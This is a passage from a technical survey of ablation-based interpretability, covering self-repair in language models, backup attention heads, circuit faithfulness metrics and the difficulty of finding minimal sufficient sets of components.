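MLP layers can also repair an ablation by subtracting less from a logit. McGrath and colleagues call this subtraction erasure, and at layer 23 of Chinchilla 7B almost all the response to an ablated attention layer came from MLP layers erasing less. Rushing and Nanda explain the arithmetic with a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the first component removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3*x* and the measured repair is 0.7*x*.

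They traced the effect to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. They ablated one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer. On more than 40 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's lost direct effect. The neurons responsible change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens. They estimate that roughly 40 percent of the neurons in such a layer also shift by small amounts that mostly cancel.

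Unlike a backup head, a suppressor that relaxes has not taken over the lost function. In the arithmetic example, the first component contributed a net 0.3*x* to the intact model, which is what the ablation measures. The direct effect overstates this contribution because it leaves out a subtraction that the component causes. With a backup head, the ablation understates the component's contribution. The self-repair formula gives a positive number in both cases.

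### The final normalization

Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. The model then divides everything that remains by a smaller factor S′, and every logit grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the consequence for a head in the last layer, with no attention or MLP layer after it:

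Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the head's direct effect were 0.1, the change would be 0.2 − 0.102, so the logit would rise by about 0.1 even though no other component had changed its output.

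For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, S exceeded S′ in 91 percent of cases under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and every case under zero ablation. Averaged over many heads and layers, the normalization restored about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda capped each token's share between 0 and 100 percent because the uncapped shares were too extreme to average, and they regard the 30 percent figure as a rough indication. In their discussion, they restate it as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity.

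The apparent effect of the normalization depends on the score. A factor that enlarges all logits by 2 percent adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4. Recent studies using logit differences find that the normalization plays a modest role. Gupta and colleagues put its contribution at no more than 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL, whose intact logit difference on the IOI task is about 4.5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5 percent of the responses checked in four instruction-tuned models to the normalization. The paper's main intervention replaces a neuron's value with its value on an opposite prompt, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

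### Attention weights that shift

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, found compensation inside a single attention head. A head computes a score for each token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In their example, three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

If a researcher ablates the first score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0. Every earlier component that helped set either score therefore looks unimportant when ablated alone.

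Gradients, which many methods use in place of ablation because they take less computation, have the same defect. A slight increase in the first score shifts weight from the second token to the first, but since both values are 1, the output does not change and the gradient is zero. Edin and colleagues looked for the pattern in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Ablating a head's two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. They estimated these effects at the head's own output to exclude compensation elsewhere in the model. To address the defect, they compute the gradient as if the weights were spread more evenly, which often keeps the terms from canceling.

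### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared several of these mechanisms in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the IOI task, they ablated the heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, a broader group than the three name movers of GPT-2 small. Because models depend on these heads to different degrees, the researchers ablated enough of them in each model to remove a similar direct effect, about 0.8 logits. They split the response into four parts that sum to the total repair. The figures are averages over 2,000 prompts.

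| Model | Direct effect removed | Less copy suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
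| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

In the three smaller models, the repair exceeded the loss, so the logit difference was slightly higher than before the ablation. A researcher who removed these heads from Pythia-1B would conclude that they do no useful work. The repair recovered 46 percent of the loss at 2.8 billion parameters and about 32 percent in the two largest models. The mechanisms also vary between models of similar size. Weaker copy suppression accounts for most of the repair at 410 million parameters but none of it at 1 billion.

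The decline occurs partly because the larger model has less suppression to lose. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the logit difference, but in the 12B model they subtract only about 0.2.

Backup heads can be present even when the net response of the other heads is small. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation but held the heads that normally respond at the outputs they had in the intact model. In the 12B model, the logit difference then fell by a further 0.30, although the net contribution of all the other heads had been only 0.07. Most of that response came from 34 heads in the 12B model and from one in the 1B model. Changes spread over many heads may partly cancel, but they did not test this.

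When the copy-suppressing heads in the 2.8B model were also held fixed, the logit difference fell by 1.77, twice the direct effect that had been removed. The damage without repair was therefore much larger than the direct effect suggested, and breakage and repair had offset each other in the net figure.

These results come from one task with templated sentences. They are still evidence against assuming that one model's repair rate applies to another, since the same measurement ranges from 32 to 128 percent within a single family. The 70 percent repair rate for Chinchilla 7B, measured for whole layers on factual recall, is within that range but well above the 32 percent for Pythia-6.9B.

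### A reaction, or opposition that was there all along

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is a fixed coupling between components, already at work in the intact model, and that ablation only exposes it. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that one component switches on when another fails. A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it gives only two points, before and after, and both a switch and a constant slope can fit them.

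They therefore varied the ablated signal gradually. Their task was to judge statements true or false, and in each of four models one or two neurons carried more than half the effect on the verdict. Each true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for one fact. The researchers define a dose λ, which is 1 when the neuron keeps its normal value, −1 when it takes the value from the partner statement, and 0 halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit (a neuron or a single direction in a component's output) contributed to the verdict at each dose. The contributions followed a straight line:

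E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with a negative slope γ opposes the main signal and contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

A backup head that normally contributes little can fit such a line. With own = 0.21 and γ = −0.14, a unit contributes 0.07 at dose 1 and 0.21 at dose 0, matching the backup head in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The match is only illustrative, because that head's figures are direct effects and Ahmad and colleagues measure total effects. In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

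There is good evidence that many responses are proportional to dose, at least for that one true-or-false judgment. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this evidence doesn't exclude other smooth curves. The response also levels off beyond dose −1. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so their ratio of opposing to supporting units is weak evidence about the ratio in models generally.

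Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down in the next layer's input, the opposition grew or shrank almost linearly. When they removed the earlier output entirely, some layers began to write in its direction, which amounts to repair. However, the measurement compares whole output vectors, and most of what those vectors contain may not affect a given logit.

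A description of the intact model should include a backup whose coupling is always active, because that backup is already part of the computation. If the component only switches on after damage, the description should count it as a spare.

### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so a network that keeps spare copies of important functions would do better in training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla without it, and Chinchilla still repairs itself. Two later findings also weaken the case for dropout. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, the two families whose designs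 include dropout.

Dropout is therefore not required, though it could still strengthen repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one name mover head grew during fine-tuning on the IOI task, and suggests dropout as one reason but does not test it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that self-repair could also arise without dropout, because training steps may occasionally break a component by accident, giving an advantage to networks that can compensate.

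Rushing and Nanda discuss a second explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. If a researcher removes the head that would have supplied "Mary", the error is still there when the stream reaches the next head that can correct it.

They found some heads that behave as the hypothesis predicts. When they fed a head's output back into its own input, some heads contributed less, as if the task were already done. The backup name movers also start copying names if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it, so both groups may respond to the same cue. However, their anecdotal impression was that previous-token heads and induction heads do not benefit from repair. The S-inhibition heads are also hard to explain, because they act through later heads, and the idea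 that each layer independently improves a draft does not easily account for such a chain.

Gupta and colleagues report a related pattern in the logit difference, which they measured after every layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the difference rose above its final value and then fell, which would give late suppression something to correct. In the two largest models, it reached its maximum only at the end. But when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, the rise and fall disappeared from all six models.

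Much of what researchers call repair may be a side effect of how models process any input. The final normalization applies the same formula to every input, and its response to a removed component follows from that formula. Copy suppression probably exists for its effect on ordinary predictions, since removing the direct effect of head 7 in layer 10 moves GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues discuss this explanation among several theories of why such heads form and leave the question open.

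### What repair and breakage do to the count

Removing one component at a time undercounts important components because the rest of the model repairs part of the damage. Suppose a component counts as necessary when its removal has a total effect of at least *t*. If the rest of the model restores a fraction *r* of the component's direct effect, that direct effect must be at least *t*/(1 − *r*). With *t* = 0.3, the minimum is 1.0 in Chinchilla's middle layers, where repair is 70 percent, and 0.44 in Pythia-12B, where it is 32 percent. A fixed threshold therefore requires different direct effects in different models, and in different layers of one model.

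Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited practical harm to circuit searches. A search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, not how much it matters. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they would still rank at the top even if repair hid a large fraction of their measured effect. The errors would fall on borderline components. This argument depends on repair being partial, but repair was complete in the three smaller Pythia models.

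The undercount can persist even when researchers remove several components at once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a test on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Ablating the five heads that did this most clearly in each model removed between 3.6 percent of the ability, in GPT-2 large, and 63.7 percent, in another model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1 percent. These losses do not show whether other heads increased their output or had been supplying enough all along, as in the case of the ten equal contributions.

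Breakage makes the count too high. Some of it reflects real dependence, as when removing an S-inhibition head makes the name movers attend to the wrong name. The rest is damage from giving later layers an input they never receive in normal use. The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Mean ablation sets it to about 3, which is dose 0, and removes only the difference between the two. Zero ablation sets it to dose −3, well below its value on the false statement, so it removes the signal and also pushes the verdict in the opposite direction. The size of the overshoot depends on the neuron's two values, and the experimenter does not choose it.

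*Accordion* (2026) gives an example of overcounting in a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by amounts that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token. Removing all three together raised it by 8.07, slightly less than the average single removal. One plausible explanation is that each repeated layer depends on its repeated neighbors, so removing one gives the others unsuitable input, but the experiment does not identify the mechanism. For layers spaced further apart, such as 7, 11 and 15, the sum of the separate increases was close to the joint increase.

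Some of these errors have partial remedies. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalization factor fixed, or removing a component's output only from the input of particular later components. None of these methods reveals a backup head that takes over, and researchers still have to decide whether to count such a head.

Edin and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to decide which components are responsible for an output. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at once and either shot would kill, both are responsible, even though removing one changes nothing. But if an assassin kills someone who would otherwise have died of cancer, the cancer is not responsible for the death. By this standard, two heads that both copy "Nobel" in the intact model are responsible for the output, while a head that starts copying only after the first one fails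 is not. Ablating one head at a time would miss the two active heads as well as the backup.

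## Keeping only a chosen set of components

Self-repair interferes less with a test that keeps only a chosen set of components, because ablating everything outside the set also ablates any backup components there. But a set that passes may be one of many, and whether it passes depends on choices the researcher makes before running the test.

### The procedure

Finding and testing a sufficient set takes six steps:

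1. Choose the task and write prompts that represent it.
2. Choose the unit, such as heads, neurons or edges, and decide which parts of the model always stay on.
3. Choose the replacement value for everything outside the set.
4. Choose a score and a tolerance, which is how far the set's score may lie from the full model's.
5. Search for a small set that stays within the tolerance.
6. Run the set alone on prompts that played no part in the search.

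Wang and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit by hand, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences. When only the circuit ran, the average fell by 0.46 to about 3.10, which they report as 87 percent of the full model's performance. They call this closeness faithfulness.

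A smaller set does better on the same test. Removing the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads leaves 13 of the 26 heads, with a gap of 0.1. Faithfulness alone therefore does not justify including the other 13 heads. Wang and colleagues included them because they also wanted to cover what the model falls back on, which this test does not measure.

The 26 heads are sufficient only when the MLP layers are left on. Wang and colleagues found that ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them left the model unable to do the task. Including the MLP layers the task needs would raise the count above 26.

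The last step matters because a circuit can fit the prompts used to find it better than it fits the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how circuits found on one version of a prompt score on other versions, where a score of 1 matches the full model. In one family of prompts, the versions had two to eight commas. The circuit found on four-comma prompts scored 0.79 on those prompts, 0.51 on two-comma prompts and 0.87 on seven-comma prompts. The circuit found on two-comma prompts scored 0.00 even on two-comma prompts. In another family, where only the wording changed, every circuit scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on every version.

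### Three ways to search

Automated searches either remove components one by one, rank them with gradients, or train a mask. The differences are easiest to see in the Nobel example, where heads P and B both copy the word and neuron U needs only one copy.

The best-known greedy method is ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It tests edges one at a time, working from the output back toward the input. According to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), ACDC ablates an edge from the current circuit and leaves it out if this increases the distance between the circuit's predictions and the full model's by less than a threshold. The distance is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical. On the IOI task, every head that the original study recovered belongs to the circuit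 of Wang and colleagues.

On the same example, ACDC keeps only one of the two interchangeable heads, as the single pass of deletions does, and which one it keeps depends on the order of its tests.

Gradient ranking is much cheaper, because it estimates the effect of ablating every edge from a few runs of the model:

effect ≈ (replacement value − original value) × gradient

The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest effects. Suppose U's output is min(1, p + b), where p and b are the signals from P and B, and each signal is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the replacement prompt. On the original prompt the sum is 2, so a small change in p or b leaves the output at 1 and both gradients are zero. Both heads therefore score 0, although replacing both signals would reduce the output to 0.

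Integrated gradients refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the replacement and the original; *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* uses five. In the example, the output rises with p over the first half of the path and is flat after that. The average gradient is about 0.5, and both heads get the same score of 0.5 (ignoring the sign). The ranking therefore keeps both or neither, depending on the cutoff. It can keep just one only if their scores differ, for example because B is inactive in the intact model and its value is the same on both prompts.

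The third approach is to learn a mask. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its real output passes through, with the replacement value making up the rest. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the mismatch with the target behavior plus a penalty, λ times their sum. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) treats the search for edges as an optimization problem of this kind. In the Nobel example, the output is intact as long as the numbers for P and B add up to at least 1, so (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all work and have the same penalty. Once training pushes every number to 0 or 1, the smallest set that works has one head, and the starting values and random seed can determine which one.

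Chang and Bergen used a learned mask to find the parts of a language model that predict the next word from the current word alone. The mask kept individual weights or set them to zero, and it always kept the embeddings. They trained masks with eight values of the penalty λ, from 0 to 1,000, because the penalty affects how many weights are kept. In Pythia 1B, a mask that kept 0.17 percent of the non-embedding weights gave next-word surprisals (negative log probabilities) that correlated at 0.959 with those of a simple word-pair model. The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of the full model's size.

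### How the choices change the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. When they re-scored the IOI circuit, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating the unused components at every token position also gave lower scores than keeping each head only at its own position. Scores rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. When they ablated edges at specific positions, the method they consider closest to the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, the median score was well above 100 percent.

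The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of averages, which Wang and colleagues used, is 100 percent. The ratios on the two prompts are 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they averaged the ratios. A few single-prompt scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The IOI circuit matches the model on average but differs widely from it on many prompts.

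The replacement value affects which components belong in the set. A component that only supplies a constant can be left out under mean ablation, which preserves the constant, but may be needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information unchanged, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but it does under zero ablation. Earlier comparisons searched with resample ablation but counted the edge as part of the true circuit, so they penalized search methods for missing it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

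They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task definition. They recommend zero ablation if the explanation should cover how GPT-2 decides that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names. Mean ablation usually needs fewer components because the mean activations already lead the model to output a name.

The score matters just as much. The table compares two invented circuits with a full model that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49, which is its average on the IOI task. All the other words count as one group in the KL divergence.

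| | "Mary" | "John" | Mary above John? | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.49 | 0.014 | yes | 3.56 | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.20 | 0.006 | yes | 3.56 | 0.22 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.37 | 0.136 | yes | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Both circuits are perfectly accurate if the test is only whether "Mary" ranks above "John". Circuit 1 has 100 percent of the full model's logit difference and circuit 2 has 28 percent, but circuit 2's overall output is closer to the full model's. A circuit usually needs fewer components to be accurate than to match all the probabilities. The ACDC study preferred KL divergence because it worked well on nearly every task tried and does not require choosing a wrong answer for comparison.

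A stricter tolerance tends to keep more components, whichever score is used. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses ACDC with a threshold of 0.03 and notes that lower thresholds give circuits with more edges.

### Scoring a method at every size

One response to this sensitivity is to stop judging a single circuit at a single tolerance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. They run each one with the remaining edges set to their values on a matched prompt that usually has a different answer. Their faithfulness score is

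f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 2, and the fully ablated model scores −4 because it now prefers the other answer. Then f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 75 percent, while dividing 2 by 4 would give 50 percent.

Mueller and colleagues combine the ten scores in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and f = 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits all have f = 1.3 gets a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3. A method whose circuits all have f = 0.8 gets a CPR of 0.8 and a CMD of 0.2, which is worse on CPR but better on CMD. They recommend CPR for finding the parts that help the model do a task,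 and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance.

The gap between the two is large in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with f = 3.48, which would score well on CPR and very poorly on CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD also penalizes methods for correctly finding components with a strong negative effect, because including them in a circuit lowers f.

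The benchmark also tests whether circuits generalize. Its private IOI test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data. These are the CMD scores for the IOI task:

| Search method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ablating each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ranking of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 |
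| Gradient ranking of edges, averaged over five steps | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ranking of heads and MLP layers | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Learned mask on edges | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by ablating it, did much worse on Qwen than the gradient methods that approximate this effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this slow method, and that the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. Rankings of whole heads and MLP layers score badly partly because of how the benchmark measures size. It counts a head as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits built from whole heads count as large.

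CMD is a poor measure of how small a sufficient set can be. Circuit size runs from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, so circuits with fewer than 1 percent of the edges account for less than 1 percent of the area. A method that stays at f = 0 until it reaches f = 1 at 2 percent of the edges would get a CMD of about 0.014, while one that reached f = 1 with 0.1 percent of the edges would get 0. Methods that score 0.02 and 0.03 could therefore need very different numbers of edges.

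This may help explain a conflict with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compared methods at a fixed circuit size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from the averaged gradient ranking recovered 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. Mueller and colleagues found that the averaged gradient ranking was the best method overall, but their comparison did not include ACDC. The fixed-size comparison is more relevant for finding a small set that works alone.

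The benchmark's scores have become common anyway. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses both measures, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to test a new way of ranking components in Llama 3.1.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Checking whether a given set of heads works on a list of prompts takes one run per prompt. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder because there are so many candidates. GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10^28 sets of 26 heads.

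A search cannot always skip most of the candidate sets, because the result for one set may not reliably predict the results for others. Suppose a network has first-layer neurons x, a, b and c. Three second-layer neurons read the pairs {x, a}, {x, b} and {x, c}, and each fires if at least one of its inputs is on. The output is correct only if all three fire. If the second layer is always kept, the smallest sufficient set of first-layer neurons is {x}. A greedy search that tries removing x first finds that the output is still correct without it, so it drops x and then has to keep a, b and c. With 100 such pairs, it would keep 100 neurons when one is enough.

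With other pairings, the same kind of network can encode any instance of the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each group in a given collection. This problem is NP-hard, so finding a smallest sufficient set is too.

Adolfi and colleagues' NP-completeness result for multilayer perceptrons concerns a single input. They find the problem even harder when the set must work on every possible input, because even checking a candidate can then be hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Efficient methods also can't guarantee a set whose size is within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest.

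These are worst-case results, and the problem may be easy for a particular behavior in a particular model. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested greedy removal on 21 artificial systems, some with redundant pairs, and it found the smallest set every time. Each system had only ten components, so they could check every subset, and the search could try removing each remaining component at every step. In larger models, a circuit found by search gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one, unless blocking sets give a matching lower bound, as they sometimes did for the digit classifier of Hadad and colleagues.

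### A simulated walking circuit

Mahdavi and colleagues study a case where giving the answer takes several numbers, using a computer simulation of the part of a fruit fly's nervous system that drives walking. An earlier group built the simulation, which has 4,604 neurons, from a map of the fly's neurons and their connections. Stimulating one of them makes the 144 motor neurons fire in a rhythm, and the behavior counts as working if that rhythm scores at least 0.5. The earlier group also published a reduced circuit of 148 neurons.

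Those 148 neurons include the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, 145 in total, which every candidate set must contain because a search could otherwise pass the test by removing the neurons that define the task. The other three are interneurons, which connect neurons to one another, and are numbered 277, 617 and 1167 in the simulation. Mahdavi and colleagues ran each set on 32 random draws of the simulation's parameters that no search had used, and recorded how far the rhythm score fell. They tolerated an average loss of up to 0.05, with at most 20 percent of the draws failing.

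| Neurons kept | Number | Average loss | Draws that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated and motor neurons only | 145 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| The same plus 277, 617 and 1167 | 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| The published circuit without any one of the three | 147 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| The published circuit with neuron 86 in place of 1167 | 148 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| The published circuit plus neuron 86 | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

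The circuit has 148 neurons by one count and three by another, because only the interneurons could be chosen. Each of the three is also necessary to the circuit, since removing any one does as much damage as removing all three. Random sets of 221 neurons also work if they contain all three, while random sets that contain none of them fail on every draw. Each of the three has a partner of the same type on the other side of the body, but replacing it with that partner breaks the rhythm.

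Neuron 1167 is necessary within the 148-neuron circuit, but that doesn't mean it is necessary in the full simulation. At a tolerance of 0.10, neuron 86 can replace 1167, so 1167 no longer belongs to every sufficient set. Even at 0.05, one search returned a 155-neuron set without 1167 that lost 0.046 in the search's own tests. That set had ten interneurons instead of three. The rest of the network can therefore do what 1167 does, but it takes more neurons. In the pass-or-fail table above, 1167 looks irreplaceable only because the circuit around it is so small.

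The count changes again if every draw, and not only the average, must stay within 0.05. The 148-neuron circuit fails this rule because it lost 0.332 on its worst draw. Adding neuron 86 reduces the worst loss to 0.004, so the count under this rule is 149. The smallest set based on the average leaves out neuron 86, which is useful on the worst draw but not necessary to meet the average.

Mahdavi and colleagues also changed the task while keeping the simulation, the search and the tolerance the same. When the task was to make half of the usual motor neurons oscillate individually, the best set they found had 149 neurons. This set and the 155-neuron set for the original task contain 11 interneurons in total, and only three appear in both.

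They then applied the method to a 176,422-neuron model of the male fly's entire nervous system, using a different task. The smallest set they could certify had 113,578 neurons at a tolerance of 0.05 and 18,845 at 0.5. Chance cannot explain the first figure, because removing the same number of neurons at random raised the average loss from 0.007 to 0.727. In a smaller nerve-cord model, random removal did about as well as the search, which suggests that the model has no compact circuit. An early search on that model found only one removable neuron out of 2,488 at every tolerance, because its steps were too small for its limit of 150 runs. After a change to the search, the set had 2,487 neurons at a tolerance of 0.05 and 2,212 at 0.5. All these counts come from simulations and do not show how many neurons a living fly needs.

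### A jet classifier

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) gives an example of how misleading a high score for a single component can be. Rai and Ganguly trained a small transformer to tell whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark or a lighter particle. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random top-quark jet above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the full model reaches 0.979. They zero-ablated all but one of the 16 attention heads in its main layers, then restored five more in an order set by an earlier patching experiment. L0H1 means head 1 of layer 0.

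| Head added | Heads kept | AUC | Share of the full model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 1 | 0.868 | 88.6% |
| L3H3 | 2 | 0.892 | 91.1% |
| L1H0 | 3 | 0.905 | 92.5% |
| L0H2 | 4 | 0.909 | 92.8% |
| L1H3 | 5 | 0.947 | 96.7% |
| L1H1 | 6 | 0.953 | 97.3% |

According to this table, one head is enough to reach 85 percent of the full model's AUC, five are enough for 95 percent, and six for 97 percent. These percentages overstate how well the small sets perform, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, L0H1 alone recovers 77 percent of the full model's advantage. Even that may overstate the head's contribution, because the model's two final attention layers stay on throughout. A simple classifier that Rai and Ganguly trained on the particle inputs, before any attention layer, already reached an AUC of 0.918. The right baseline is therefore the AUC with all 16 heads ablated.

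Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, about the same as L0H1 alone, but their scores varied widely. Eight of the 200 random sets matched or beat the chosen six, so the chosen circuit is better than most sets of its size but not the only good one.

L1H3 adds 3.8 percentage points when it joins the four heads above it in the table, more than any other head added after the first. Rai and Ganguly conclude that L1H3 works only once those heads are present, because it passes on information from them. The table is consistent with that, but it shows only one order, so we can't tell from it what L1H3 would have added earlier. Removing heads one at a time from the full model gives a different ranking: ablating L1H3 lowers the average logit difference by 1.47, almost as much as the 1.49 for L0H1.

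They also ablated the six heads in pairs and read the results as evidence of redundancy, but in all four pairs where both heads are in the same layer, the loss from ablating both is the same as the loss from ablating just one of them. For example, the loss from ablating L0H1 and L0H2 together is 0.732, the same as for L0H2 alone, although the loss for L0H1 alone is about twice as large. The most likely explanation is that the code switched the first head back on when it switched off the second. If the keep-only runs used the same code, the scores in the table would be for larger sets of heads than the ones listed.

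## Removing sets of components to find the backups

Either of the tests described so far can miss a backup component. Ablating the backup alone does little while the component it backs up still works, and a small sufficient set can leave it out. To find it, researchers have to ablate all the components it stands in for at once and see how the rest of the model changes.

### The eight backup name movers

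Wang and colleagues found the backups in the IOI circuit while checking for copies of known heads that they had missed. Most classes of heads had several members, which suggested redundancy, so they ablated all three name movers together. To their surprise, the average logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

They then repeated the measurement that had identified the name movers. It replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated names, but only along the paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's direct influence on the answer. With the name movers removed, heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 percent. They describe this choice as arbitrary and add that the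 exact selection changes the circuit's behavior little, so the number of heads partly reflects the cutoff.

The eight heads do not all do the same job.

| Heads | Attend from the final "to" mainly to | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Mary" | Copy "Mary", as the name movers do |
| 2 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | Copy both names |
| 1 | The first "John" | Copies "John" |
| 1 | The second "John" | Copies "John" according to the main text, writes "negatively" according to the appendix |

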